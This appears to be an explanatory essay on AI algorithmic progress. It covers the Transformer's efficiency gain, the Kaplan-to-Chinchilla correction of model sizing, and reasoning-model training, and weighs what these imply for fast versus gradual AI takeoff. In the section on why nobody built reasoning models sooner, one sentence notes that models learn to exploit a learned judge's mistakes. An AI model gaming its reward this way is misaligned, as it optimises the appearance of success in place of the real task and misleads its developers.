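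Gundlach and colleagues used their results to reconstruct the total efficiency gain at 2023 computing budgets. They measured each idea's share in doublings of efficiency, since separate gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| The 2022 correction of model sizes | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |

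The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and 88 percent of it comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining innovations, in the last row, together contribute much less than a factor of ten. Most of that is a factor of two for mixture-of-experts models, which the team took from other studies. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate, and the researchers suggest better data and many small innovations they did not test could explain the difference.

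These gains went mainly to those who could afford large training runs. Someone limited to 10¹⁶ operations may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold improvement that hardware typically provides over ten years.

### How firm the measurement is

The reconstruction requires an enormous extrapolation. The team ran its final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Ho, points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations. The 2023 budget is about 10²², more than 100,000 times as much.

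Small errors in the curves can therefore change the total gain a great deal. The exponents for LSTMs and Transformers differ by only 0.026. If the true difference is up to 25 percent larger or smaller, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves fit the smaller runs perfectly. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so the conclusion that a few ideas mattered most is more certain than the size of the total gain.

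The result also depends on the LSTM chosen for comparison. Gundlach's team used a plain version of the kind available in 2012. They found little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas many people had spent years learning to scale Transformers. They acknowledge that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. By 2017 researchers were also combining recurrent networks with attention. The estimated gain of 77 at 2017 budgets therefore probably overstates how much the Transformer improved on its best competitors when it appeared.

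The measured pace of progress depends on which older model is used as the baseline. If developers keep training the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with larger budgets each year and invent nothing new, its efficiency relative to an LSTM appears to improve by 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow. Yet it stays exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A historical chart can therefore show rapid, steady progress in methods for years after the last important invention.

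This complicates Christiano's belief that new ideas were increasingly interchangeable with modest increases in model size. His belief fits most innovations after 2017 well, since each was worth less than a factor of two, but it doesn't fit the Transformer, because matching its gain of several hundredfold with a larger LSTM would have been unaffordable.

### Better data and untested innovations

The experiments leave out most improvements in training data. Patel and Han measured these improvements in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by pairing network designs and training methods from 2019 to 2025 with text collections from the same years. They scored each model on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on prediction error. With 10¹⁹ operations, better data provided a gain of 12, compared with 3.7 from better designs and training methods.

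Their earliest design was GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so these figures do not measure the Transformer's own contribution, but they support the finding that later design changes saved little computation. Patel and Han warn against dismissing those changes, because many stop large training runs from failing or running out of memory. An innovation that makes a run of 10²⁵ operations possible may save no computation in a run of 10¹⁹. Careful selection of data may also help small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too.

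Mixture-of-experts models may deserve more credit. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites one study that estimated a sevenfold gain from them at 10²² operations, and another that estimated a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ operations. Both studies found that the gain grew with scale. The two estimates are inconsistent, but if either is right, the last row of the reconstruction is too small and mixture-of-experts belongs on the short list of important ideas.

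Byrnes, who expects an undiscovered method to replace language models, reviewed the same evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that, apart from the Transformer, changes to the basic learning method since 2018 have made training about ten times more efficient. A commenter objected that recent models contain more than a dozen innovations that Gundlach's team had not tested, and that one of them alone might double efficiency. One of the researchers replied that the team had set out to explain progress only up to 2023.

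Byrnes also checked his estimate against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs about $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. He suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from multiplying a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. Other combinations would also give 600, so the breakdown shows only that his account is possible.

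### Few important ideas and mostly gradual progress

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that methods improved less regularly than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of design. Yudkowsky would expect this. The field had many capable researchers, but most of the measured gain came from one idea, and counting the researchers would not have predicted when it would arrive.

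Performance improved much more smoothly than the ideas behind it. Training computation was growing about fourfold a year, so even the full 77-fold gain in 2017 equaled only about three years of that growth, and the practical jump was probably smaller. The rest of the benefit came as developers paid for larger runs. By the time GPT-3 appeared, OpenAI could predict its error from smaller models of the same design.

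In comments on the 2021 exchange, Branwen argued that the Transformer should still count against Christiano. Researchers had almost never built LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters, because larger ones performed so little better. Branwen thought that without the Transformer, OpenAI would have spent $10 million on a recurrent version of GPT-3 and been disappointed, and the field would have stagnated. A year earlier, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen had thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at a higher cost.

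Christiano agreed that the Transformer was important but doubted that the field would have stood still without it. Attention was already popular, so other researchers might soon have found something similar. He also thought it mattered that LSTMs ran into trouble at a scale that was still small and cheap, before the large increases in spending. He would expect a sudden takeoff if developers were using 10³⁰ operations on methods that had stopped improving much at 10²⁵, and someone then found a replacement more than ten times as efficient. But he considered this unlikely in a large field.

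A long delay would have made the Transformer's arrival more abrupt. If nobody had found it until LSTM runs reached 10²² operations, the curves above imply that it would have immediately cut the computation needed by a factor of about 340, equivalent to four years of growth in computing budgets. Forethought's essay explains that such a delay would be hard to sustain because larger budgets make a neglected idea easier to notice. At that scale, even a clumsy version with a tenth of the benefit would be 34 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly miss it.

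Byrnes, by contrast, points out that developers seem to have come close to the Transformer's limits quickly, which supports a view he loosely associates with Christiano. In 2018 Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match that year's best results within three years. Byrnes thinks the developers of his hidden method would find the remaining improvements just as fast, which is one reason he expects a sudden takeoff. Efficient search can make progress smoother while a design is in use but make the change to a better design more abrupt.

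Gundlach and colleagues add that some ideas might perform worse than existing methods in small tests and better only in large ones. Researchers with small budgets would reasonably abandon such an idea, leaving it to the few companies that can afford to test it at full scale. It could stay hidden even in a field with thousands of researchers, because only a handful would see the evidence for it.

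## A costly shared mistake: how large to make a model, 2020 to 2022

The companies that followed OpenAI in building very large language models had money, talented researchers and a published formula for choosing a model's size. For about two years, most of them made their models too large and trained them on too little text.

### The choice between size and text

With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model briefly or a smaller one for longer. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so

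computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Doubling a model's size on the same budget therefore halves the text it can be trained on. The best size is large enough for the model to learn what the text contains, but small enough that the budget allows training on enough text to use that capacity.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI study that found the steady relationship between computation and error, estimated how the best model size changes as computing budgets grow. In March 2022, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*.

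| Rule | Best model size | Best amount of text | With 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | Grows as C^0.73 | Grows as C^0.27 | 29 times the size, 3.5 times the text |
| Hoffmann, 2022 | Grows as C^0.50 | Grows as C^0.50 | 10 times the size, 10 times the text |

Kaplan's team concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Under Hoffmann's rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of how much compute is available. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

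### Gopher and Chinchilla

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann's team calculated that the best model for the same amount of compute would have only 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

- Gopher: 6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³ operations
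- Chinchilla: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations

The approximation makes Chinchilla's budget look 17 percent larger than Gopher's, but the researchers treat the two as equal. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 percent compared with Gopher's 54.4 percent, and did worse on only four of 62 tasks. The team also changed the training method slightly and used a different mix of text, which may explain some of the improvement.

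Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much computation to run as Gopher. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so processing a trillion tokens would take 5.6 × 10²³ operations with Gopher, more than its training took, and 1.4 × 10²³ with Chinchilla.

To estimate how much of Gopher's training was wasted, one can use a curve that Hoffmann's team fitted to their results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found mistakes in the original fit. Its stated precision would have required more than 600,000 experiments, and the team had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected version is

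error = 1.817 + 482 / parameters^0.348 + 2,085 / tokens^0.366

Gopher's error of 2.00 includes about 1.82 that no model can remove, 0.050 from its limited number of parameters and 0.132 from its limited text. A better-balanced model with 47 billion parameters, trained on 890 billion tokens, could reach the same error with half the computation. With the original constants, a third of the computation would be enough. Gopher therefore wasted between half and two-thirds of its computation.

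Applying the corrected curve to the other large models listed by Hoffmann's team gives a rough idea of the waste across the field.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Computation wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 39% |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 40% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 48% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 50% |
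| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 66% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | Almost none |

Together, the first five models wasted more than half of their computation. At the estimated price of GPT-3's training, the waste comes to about $18 million, a large share of these projects' budgets but very little for companies that spent billions on research each year.

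However, the loss grew as models got larger. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho's team estimates that switching rules gave a 1.75-fold gain at GPT-2's scale and a fourfold gain at the scale of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022. The curve above gives only a 1.7-fold gain for PaLM itself, so these estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

### How the error arose

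Kaplan's team had extrapolated from small models, and several of their choices distorted the results for the smallest ones. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the old result on two text datasets and then corrected the method step by step. The table shows the exponent for model size after each change.

| Method | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
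|---|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the network's last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reduce the adjustments toward the end of each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune other settings for each size, without that reduction | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The sequence starts above 0.73 because Kaplan's team first measured 0.88 and then partly corrected for one of these problems.

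The last layer gives a score to each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Kaplan's team left it out when counting parameters and computation. For a small network with six layers and a width of 256, they would have counted 4.7 million parameters and missed another 12.9 million. In GPT-2, the omitted layer adds only about 5 percent to the count. If the best size and the best amount of text both grew 88-fold between these two networks, Kaplan's team would have counted a more than 300-fold increase in size, and the exponent would have come out as 0.56 instead of 0.50.

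Warmup is the opening phase of training, when developers gradually increase the size of the adjustments to the network. Kaplan's team used a warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. The smallest models should have finished training before then, so they needed extra text to get through the warmup. This made small models seem to need more text than they did, so the need for text seemed to grow slowly with model size. The team also had every model process about 524,000 tokens between adjustments, which left the best small models with only a few hundred adjustments.

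Hoffmann's team had instead thought that Kaplan's team went wrong by judging models partway through long training runs, before the adjustments had become small. Porian's team found that correcting this barely changed the exponent, and they matched Hoffmann's rule without making that correction. The mistaken explanation has outlasted Kaplan's rule, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still attributes the error to measurements from early in unfinished training runs.

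Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute more of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. They started with Hoffmann's curve, left out the parameters that Kaplan's team had left out, and considered only models of the sizes Kaplan had used. These two changes alone produced an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They did not identify the warmup problem, which may be why they explain Kaplan's final figure of 0.73 better than the original 0.88.

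### Who could have found it

Each of Porian's experiments used between 1.5 and 3 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of the number used to train Gopher. At GPT-3's estimated price per operation, each would cost between $2,000 and $5,000. Pearce and Song trained five tiny networks and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they used Kaplan's count. By the six-operations rule, a chip performing 10¹⁴ operations a second could in principle train all five in about 20 minutes.

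These figures make the discovery look easier than it was, because both teams already knew the right answer and were looking for the cause of the earlier error. Results from a few tiny networks would not have persuaded a company to redesign a model costing millions of dollars. Hoffmann's team used models of up to 16 billion parameters, and the largest runs in one of their experiments each took about 1/190 of the computation used to train Gopher. Any company training a model like Gopher could still have afforded that.

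Such a company could also have saved money by checking. At GPT-3's price per unit of computation, Gopher's computation would have cost about $8 million, and choosing the right size would have saved about half of that. A check that cost $200,000 including salaries (an invented figure) would have been worthwhile if it had more than a 5 percent chance of finding an error that large. The company would have kept the whole saving, so it did not have the Bank of Japan's problem. The laboratories that didn't check probably trusted the rule too much or never thought to question it.

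Kaplan's team had some reasons to doubt their result. They mentioned 2017 research that had found the opposite, that text should grow faster than model size. They also pointed out that their formulas contradicted each other at large budgets, where one predicted a lower error than another allowed for the amount of text. They placed the conflict at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. But GPT-3 used more than a third of that much computation a few months later, and Megatron-Turing NLG used about as much. Kaplan's team suggested that the conflict might mark the point where a model had learned everything that text could teach it, but did not suggest that their advice on model size might be wrong.

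The mistake was also hard to see in any one model. The corrected curve puts Chinchilla's prediction error only 1.3 percent below Gopher's, even though Chinchilla did much better on exams. A developer who trained one large model and saw it beat the previous one had no sign that a smaller model would have done even better.

Some developers may have copied GPT-3 instead of using the formula. Megatron-Turing NLG took 2.7 times as much computation as GPT-3, so by Kaplan's rule it needed about 30 percent more text, but its developers used 10 percent less. Gundlach and colleagues credit the correction with about a sixth of the efficiency gains they reconstructed, but they warn that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers followed.

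### What some laboratories may have known

In the second half of 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told about 250 people at an online meetup that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use far more computation. The Decoder's *OpenAI* reports this from an attendee's notes, which the attendee later took down at Altman's request. With ten times GPT-3's computation and a model of the same size, OpenAI could have trained it on 3 trillion tokens, or 17 per parameter, which is close to the rule DeepMind published months later.

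Altman attributed the expected progress to better data, algorithms and fine-tuning. The remark suggests that OpenAI had stopped following the old rule, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had found the new one, because there are other ways to use extra computation.

The evidence about DeepMind is weaker. Ethan Caballero, a graduate student who studied scaling laws, repeated a rumor in a 2022 interview with The Inside View, *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, that DeepMind had finished training Gopher and Chinchilla a year before publishing them. If the rumor is true, DeepMind corrected its mistake about 14 months after Kaplan's paper, and everyone else learned of the correction a year later.

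If the best laboratories knew about the error privately, the delay would be shorter for them but longer elsewhere, since a company that discovers such an error gains an advantage by staying quiet. That would also support Yudkowsky's complaint that Christiano assumes a world without secrets. But this secret did not put any one company far ahead of the others.

### A field-wide error or a quick correction

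Someone with Yudkowsky's view can point out that several rich organizations made the same error in the same direction, even though checking would have cost little and saved them money. They were relying on one paper for this question, although they looked like independent searchers.

Christiano's side can answer that the field corrected the error in 26 months, and that the improvement was modest. With training budgets growing fourfold a year, a two- to threefold gain equals six to ten months of budget growth. MMLU exam scores rose 16 points from GPT-3 in 2020 to Gopher in 2021, so Chinchilla's extra 7.6 points equaled roughly nine months of progress. In March 2022, Chinchilla beat the score that a group of forecasters had predicted for June 2023, but Gopher had already beaten their prediction for June 2022, so they were underestimating progress before the correction.

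A longer delay would have made the correction more valuable, but not enormously. Suppose developers had followed Kaplan's rule until they were using 100 times GPT-3's computation. They would have trained a model with about 5 trillion parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. According to the corrected curve, a balanced model could have matched it with a fifth of the computation. Discovering this would have helped as much as a little over a year of growth in budgets.

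The case is therefore evidence that a crowded field can be slow to check its assumptions even when the rewards are large. It is much weaker evidence that such a field will overlook a gain large enough to cause a sudden takeoff.

### Beyond 20 tokens per parameter

Later tests have mostly supported Hoffmann's rule. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that 20 tokens per parameter is also close to the best ratio on the Pile, a public collection of text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the advice holds up under various changes to the original analysis. Researchers are still improving the curve. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of both teams' formulas. When the researchers used a limited sample from one collection of models, the new formula made predictions far beyond the fitted range about six times more accurate. It barely helped when they used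 the full collection.

Developers now often train a model well past 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. That ratio gives the lowest error for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to run the model afterward. The corrected curve implies that a model half Chinchilla's size could match it after training on 3.6 trillion tokens, about 100 per parameter. Training would take 30 percent more computation, but the finished model would need half as much to process each token. The smaller model would use less computation overall after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens.

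*Large language models aren't trained enough*, a forum post, argues that forecasts based on either rule are suspect because both ignore this cost. One reply objected that people who care about running costs don't care about the size of the raw trained model. Developers can compress a large model after training to make it cheaper to run.

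## Models trained to reason at length, 2022 to 2026

In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google released a method for training a language model on its own successful solutions. In September 2024, OpenAI announced a far stronger system that appears to use the same idea. If the earlier researchers already had everything they needed to build such a system, a well-funded field with many competitors left a large gain unused for two and a half years.

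### How the training works

A language model normally starts its answer without writing out any working. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a large model solves far more problems if its prompt includes examples with the working written out. On a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM got 18 percent right without such examples and 57 percent with them. The working helps because the model bases what it writes next on the text so far, including its own intermediate results.

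STaR, a method from Stanford and Google, turned this into a way to train models. A model wrote out solutions to problems with known answers, the researchers trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer, and they repeated the process. STaR raised a small model's score on the same kind of word problems from 3 percent to 11 percent, a real improvement but unlikely to excite investors.

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a detailed public account of the modern version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned as follows.

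1. DeepSeek started with a base model, which had learned only to continue text.
2. The model wrote 16 separate attempts at a problem, each with its working.
3. A simple program checked the final answers, or ran the code if the task was programming. The reward depended on the answer and the layout, never on the style of reasoning.
4. DeepSeek adjusted the network to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
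5. The process started again with new problems.

The adjustment for each attempt depends on how it compares with the other 15:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

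The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds by luck. A model that solves a problem 16 percent of the time has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. With a 1 percent success rate, the chance falls to 15 percent, and with 0.1 percent it is under 2 percent.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each, with about 16 attempts per problem, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though nobody had asked for longer ones. As the model began to check its work, it used words such as "wait" and "mistake" five to seven times as often.

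### The gain on a mathematics contest

Both companies tested their models on the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students in which each paper has 15 questions. OpenAI's first reasoning model was o1.

| Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 12% | o1, 74% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 15.6% | R1-Zero, 77.9% |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) and compares two products that may differ in other ways. DeepSeek's comparison is cleaner because it follows one model through training. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records that DeepSeek's original January 2025 paper reported 71.0 percent for R1-Zero. The revised paper reports 77.9 percent. DeepSeek's finished product, R1, reached 79.8 percent, about the same as the 79.2 percent for o1's December 2024 version.

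AIME scores are now mainly of historical interest. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reports that two Chinese companies announced perfect scores for their AI systems on the much harder International Mathematical Olympiad.

The gain was smaller where answers are hard to check. OpenAI's human judges did not prefer an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for some writing tasks. ARC Prize reported only modest scores on its test of abstract puzzles. On a test of fixing real software, DeepSeek's R1 solved 49 percent of tasks and its ordinary chat model solved 42 percent. DeepSeek says it had done little of this training on software because checking such work takes so long.

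For a broader measure, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

o1-mini, the smaller version of o1, scored 136.6 when it appeared in September 2024. The trend for the best models without this training had reached about 132.6 and was rising by 6 points a year. Epoch's trend for reasoning models starts 4.7 points higher, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The full o1 in December was 8.4 points above the old trend, or 16 months ahead. These estimates are rough, since a single score is often uncertain by two or three points either way. Even so, the jump was far smaller than the ten-year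 jump Christiano estimated for Go.

The gain was also gradual. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily each time the company multiplied the computing power used in training or the time the model spent thinking. Knowing the method was not enough to get the whole gain at once, which fits Christiano's expectation.

### Whether progress sped up in 2024

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the speedup was real by fitting several curves to past scores and checking how well each predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. On those three, two straight lines described the scores best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two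 to three times as fast.

It is less clear that reasoning caused the change, because developers also began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning (training by reward) during the same months. The three measures that sped up consist largely of mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at an unusual programming task and no outside tools, did not speed up, although it had only about a year of earlier data.

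In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI placed the acceleration in April 2024, five months before anyone could use o1. It estimated that the pace nearly doubled, from about 8 points a year to about 15. Growth in a separate measure, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

Epoch's own scores may explain why the break came early. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. It then rose by 6.7 points in about six months, a rate of 12 points a year, through new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a slow year with a faster half-year, which makes the contrast with reasoning models look sharper than it was.

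The evidence for a faster trend since 2024 is strong. Reasoning training probably explains much of the acceleration and most of the jump in mathematics, but something else had already started raising scores.

### The case that the gain lay unused

Money was not the obstacle to training models to reason at length. *DeepSeek-R1* puts the computing cost of R1 at $294,000, including $202,000 for R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* puts the cost of the base model at about $6 million, so the extra training added about 5 percent to that.

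DeepSeek's base model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which makes it cheap to run. GPT-3 used all 175 billion of its parameters, so processing the same number of tokens would have taken nearly five times as much computation. With that much computation, R1-Zero would still have cost only about $1 million. A laboratory that expected to keep $100 million from success (a hypothetical figure) should have spent that $1 million if it saw more than a 1 percent chance of succeeding.

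These prices cover only the final runs, not salaries, failed attempts or earlier experiments on a smaller model. But even ten times the cost would have been small for Google or OpenAI.

The other ingredients were also old. DeepSeek took all the mathematics problems for this training from contests held before 2023. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo by rewarding it for winning, and STaR had already applied a simple form of the idea to language models.

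Small teams then reproduced much of the result. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an existing model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's AIME score from 27 percent to 50 percent. When they also made the model continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, the score reached 57 percent.

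But the 1,000 solutions came from a Google model that already knew how to reason at length, and copying a skill is much easier than discovering it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes how DeepSeek tried both with a 32-billion-parameter model. The version trained on R1's solutions scored 72.6 percent on the AIME, while the one that learned by trial and error scored 47.0 percent. So s1 is good evidence that the method can be copied cheaply, but weak evidence that anyone could have invented it cheaply in 2022.

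Some of the other small successes did not hold up. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several attempts to improve a tiny version of R1 with further trial and error. It could not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15 percent that one team had reported, and only one of the models improved reliably. Luck matters on a 15-question test because each answer is worth almost 7 points.

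### The case that earlier models were too weak

DeepSeek first tried the method on its own models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, where it failed, but it worked on larger models. A laboratory that had run a sensible, cheap trial on a small model would have concluded that the method did not work. Gundlach and colleagues warned that small trials can miss ideas that work only at scale.

Size alone does not explain the failure, and what a base model has already learned seems to matter more. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that by May 2025 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi had trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and used trial-and-error training to reach 56.4 percent on the AIME.

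Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025). They gave two models of about the same size identical training on a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Alibaba's Qwen rose to about 60 percent accuracy and Meta's Llama to about 30 percent. Before the training, Qwen was already more likely to check its work and to abandon an approach that was failing. When the researchers first showed Llama example solutions with these habits, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the final answers in the examples were wrong.

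This result supports both sides. Some base models lacked what the training needed, but a developer who understood the problem could have fixed it with a modest number of examples, which people could have written in 2022.

Two other obstacles would have been harder to remove. DeepSeek's collected mathematics solutions average about 6,100 tokens, while GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the question, so it would have run out of room before finishing a solution that long. DeepSeek's base model was also trained on web text full of mathematics, code and answers written by earlier AI models, some of them OpenAI's, and much of that text did not exist in 2022.

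### Whether the training adds ability

If a base model already has the ability and training only brings it out, the gain was available as soon as the base model was good enough. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for something close to that premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models solved more problems when given a few hundred.

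A base model that gets a problem right 2 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training might raise its success rate to 80 percent. Yue's measure would show almost no improvement, although the trained model is far more useful to anyone who needs one good answer. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports a similar view from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks the training moves a right answer from among the model's top 15 guesses to first place.

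There are two main replies. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a base model given hundreds of attempts often reaches the right numerical answer through bad reasoning. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained models kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) trained a model for much longer than most earlier studies had, and it solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt they gave it.

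Short training mostly makes a model more reliable, and longer training may add something new. The gain in reliability matters more to the question of delay, because it was already very useful and depended on having a good base model.

GPT-4 is the most likely earlier candidate. The model released in March 2023 scored 126.2 on Epoch's index, only 2.6 points below the version of GPT-4o released 14 months later. One version of GPT-4 could handle about 32,000 tokens, as many as DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero for most of its training. OpenAI may therefore have had a suitable model 18 months before it announced o1. Any team would have needed time to make the method work, so the avoidable delay was probably closer to one year than two.

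Applying the 2025 recipe to a large base model trained only on text from before 2022 would settle this, but nobody has done it. If the recipe worked, the case for a long delay would be much stronger.

### Why nobody did it sooner

Many laboratories wanted this result. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with AlphaGo's style of learning a "holy grail" for leading laboratories. In contrast, most computer vision experts had dismissed neural networks before 2012.

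Researchers may instead have expected the solution to be more complicated. DeepSeek succeeded by checking only the final answer. It reported that it had earlier failed with rewarding each step of the working separately and with searching through possible steps much as AlphaGo searched through moves. It also avoided using a second neural network to judge answers to reasoning problems, because models learn to exploit such a network's mistakes.

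Someone with Yudkowsky's view can say that a crowded field overlooked the simplest version of an idea it was already pursuing, and GPT-4's strength in early 2023 supports this. Others can say that the simple version had only recently begun to work and several teams found it soon afterward, which fits the failures on small models.

### How long the leader stayed ahead

OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning hidden, citing competitive advantage as one reason, but the general approach was still easy to recognize. In the online discussion *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024), the researcher Jason Rute remarked within minutes of seeing the news that the approach resembled methods that already worked for computer-checked proofs.

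Competitors also learned from the announcement that such training worked and that results kept improving with more computing power. This raised their estimates of the chance of success, which may have helped them more than the technical details.

DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI released o1-mini, and R1's arrival sent US share prices down. Some people at OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's paper, told Scientific American that other laboratories' results suggest the training method works without those examples.

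The dates and scores in Epoch AI's index show how long other models led. The table lists some of these models, each with the first model from a different developer to score higher.

| Leading model | Released | Score | First rival to pass it | Days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | Sept. 2024 | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | Dec. 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 |
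| o3 (OpenAI) | Apr. 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Aug. 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | Nov. 2025 | 153.1 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | Apr. 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 |

Twelve models took the lead between September 2024 and April 2026, and the typical one stayed ahead of other developers' models for about three and a half months. Even the longest lead, o3's seven months, seems overstated, because a model from Elon Musk's company xAI came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks, a gap much smaller than the margin of error.

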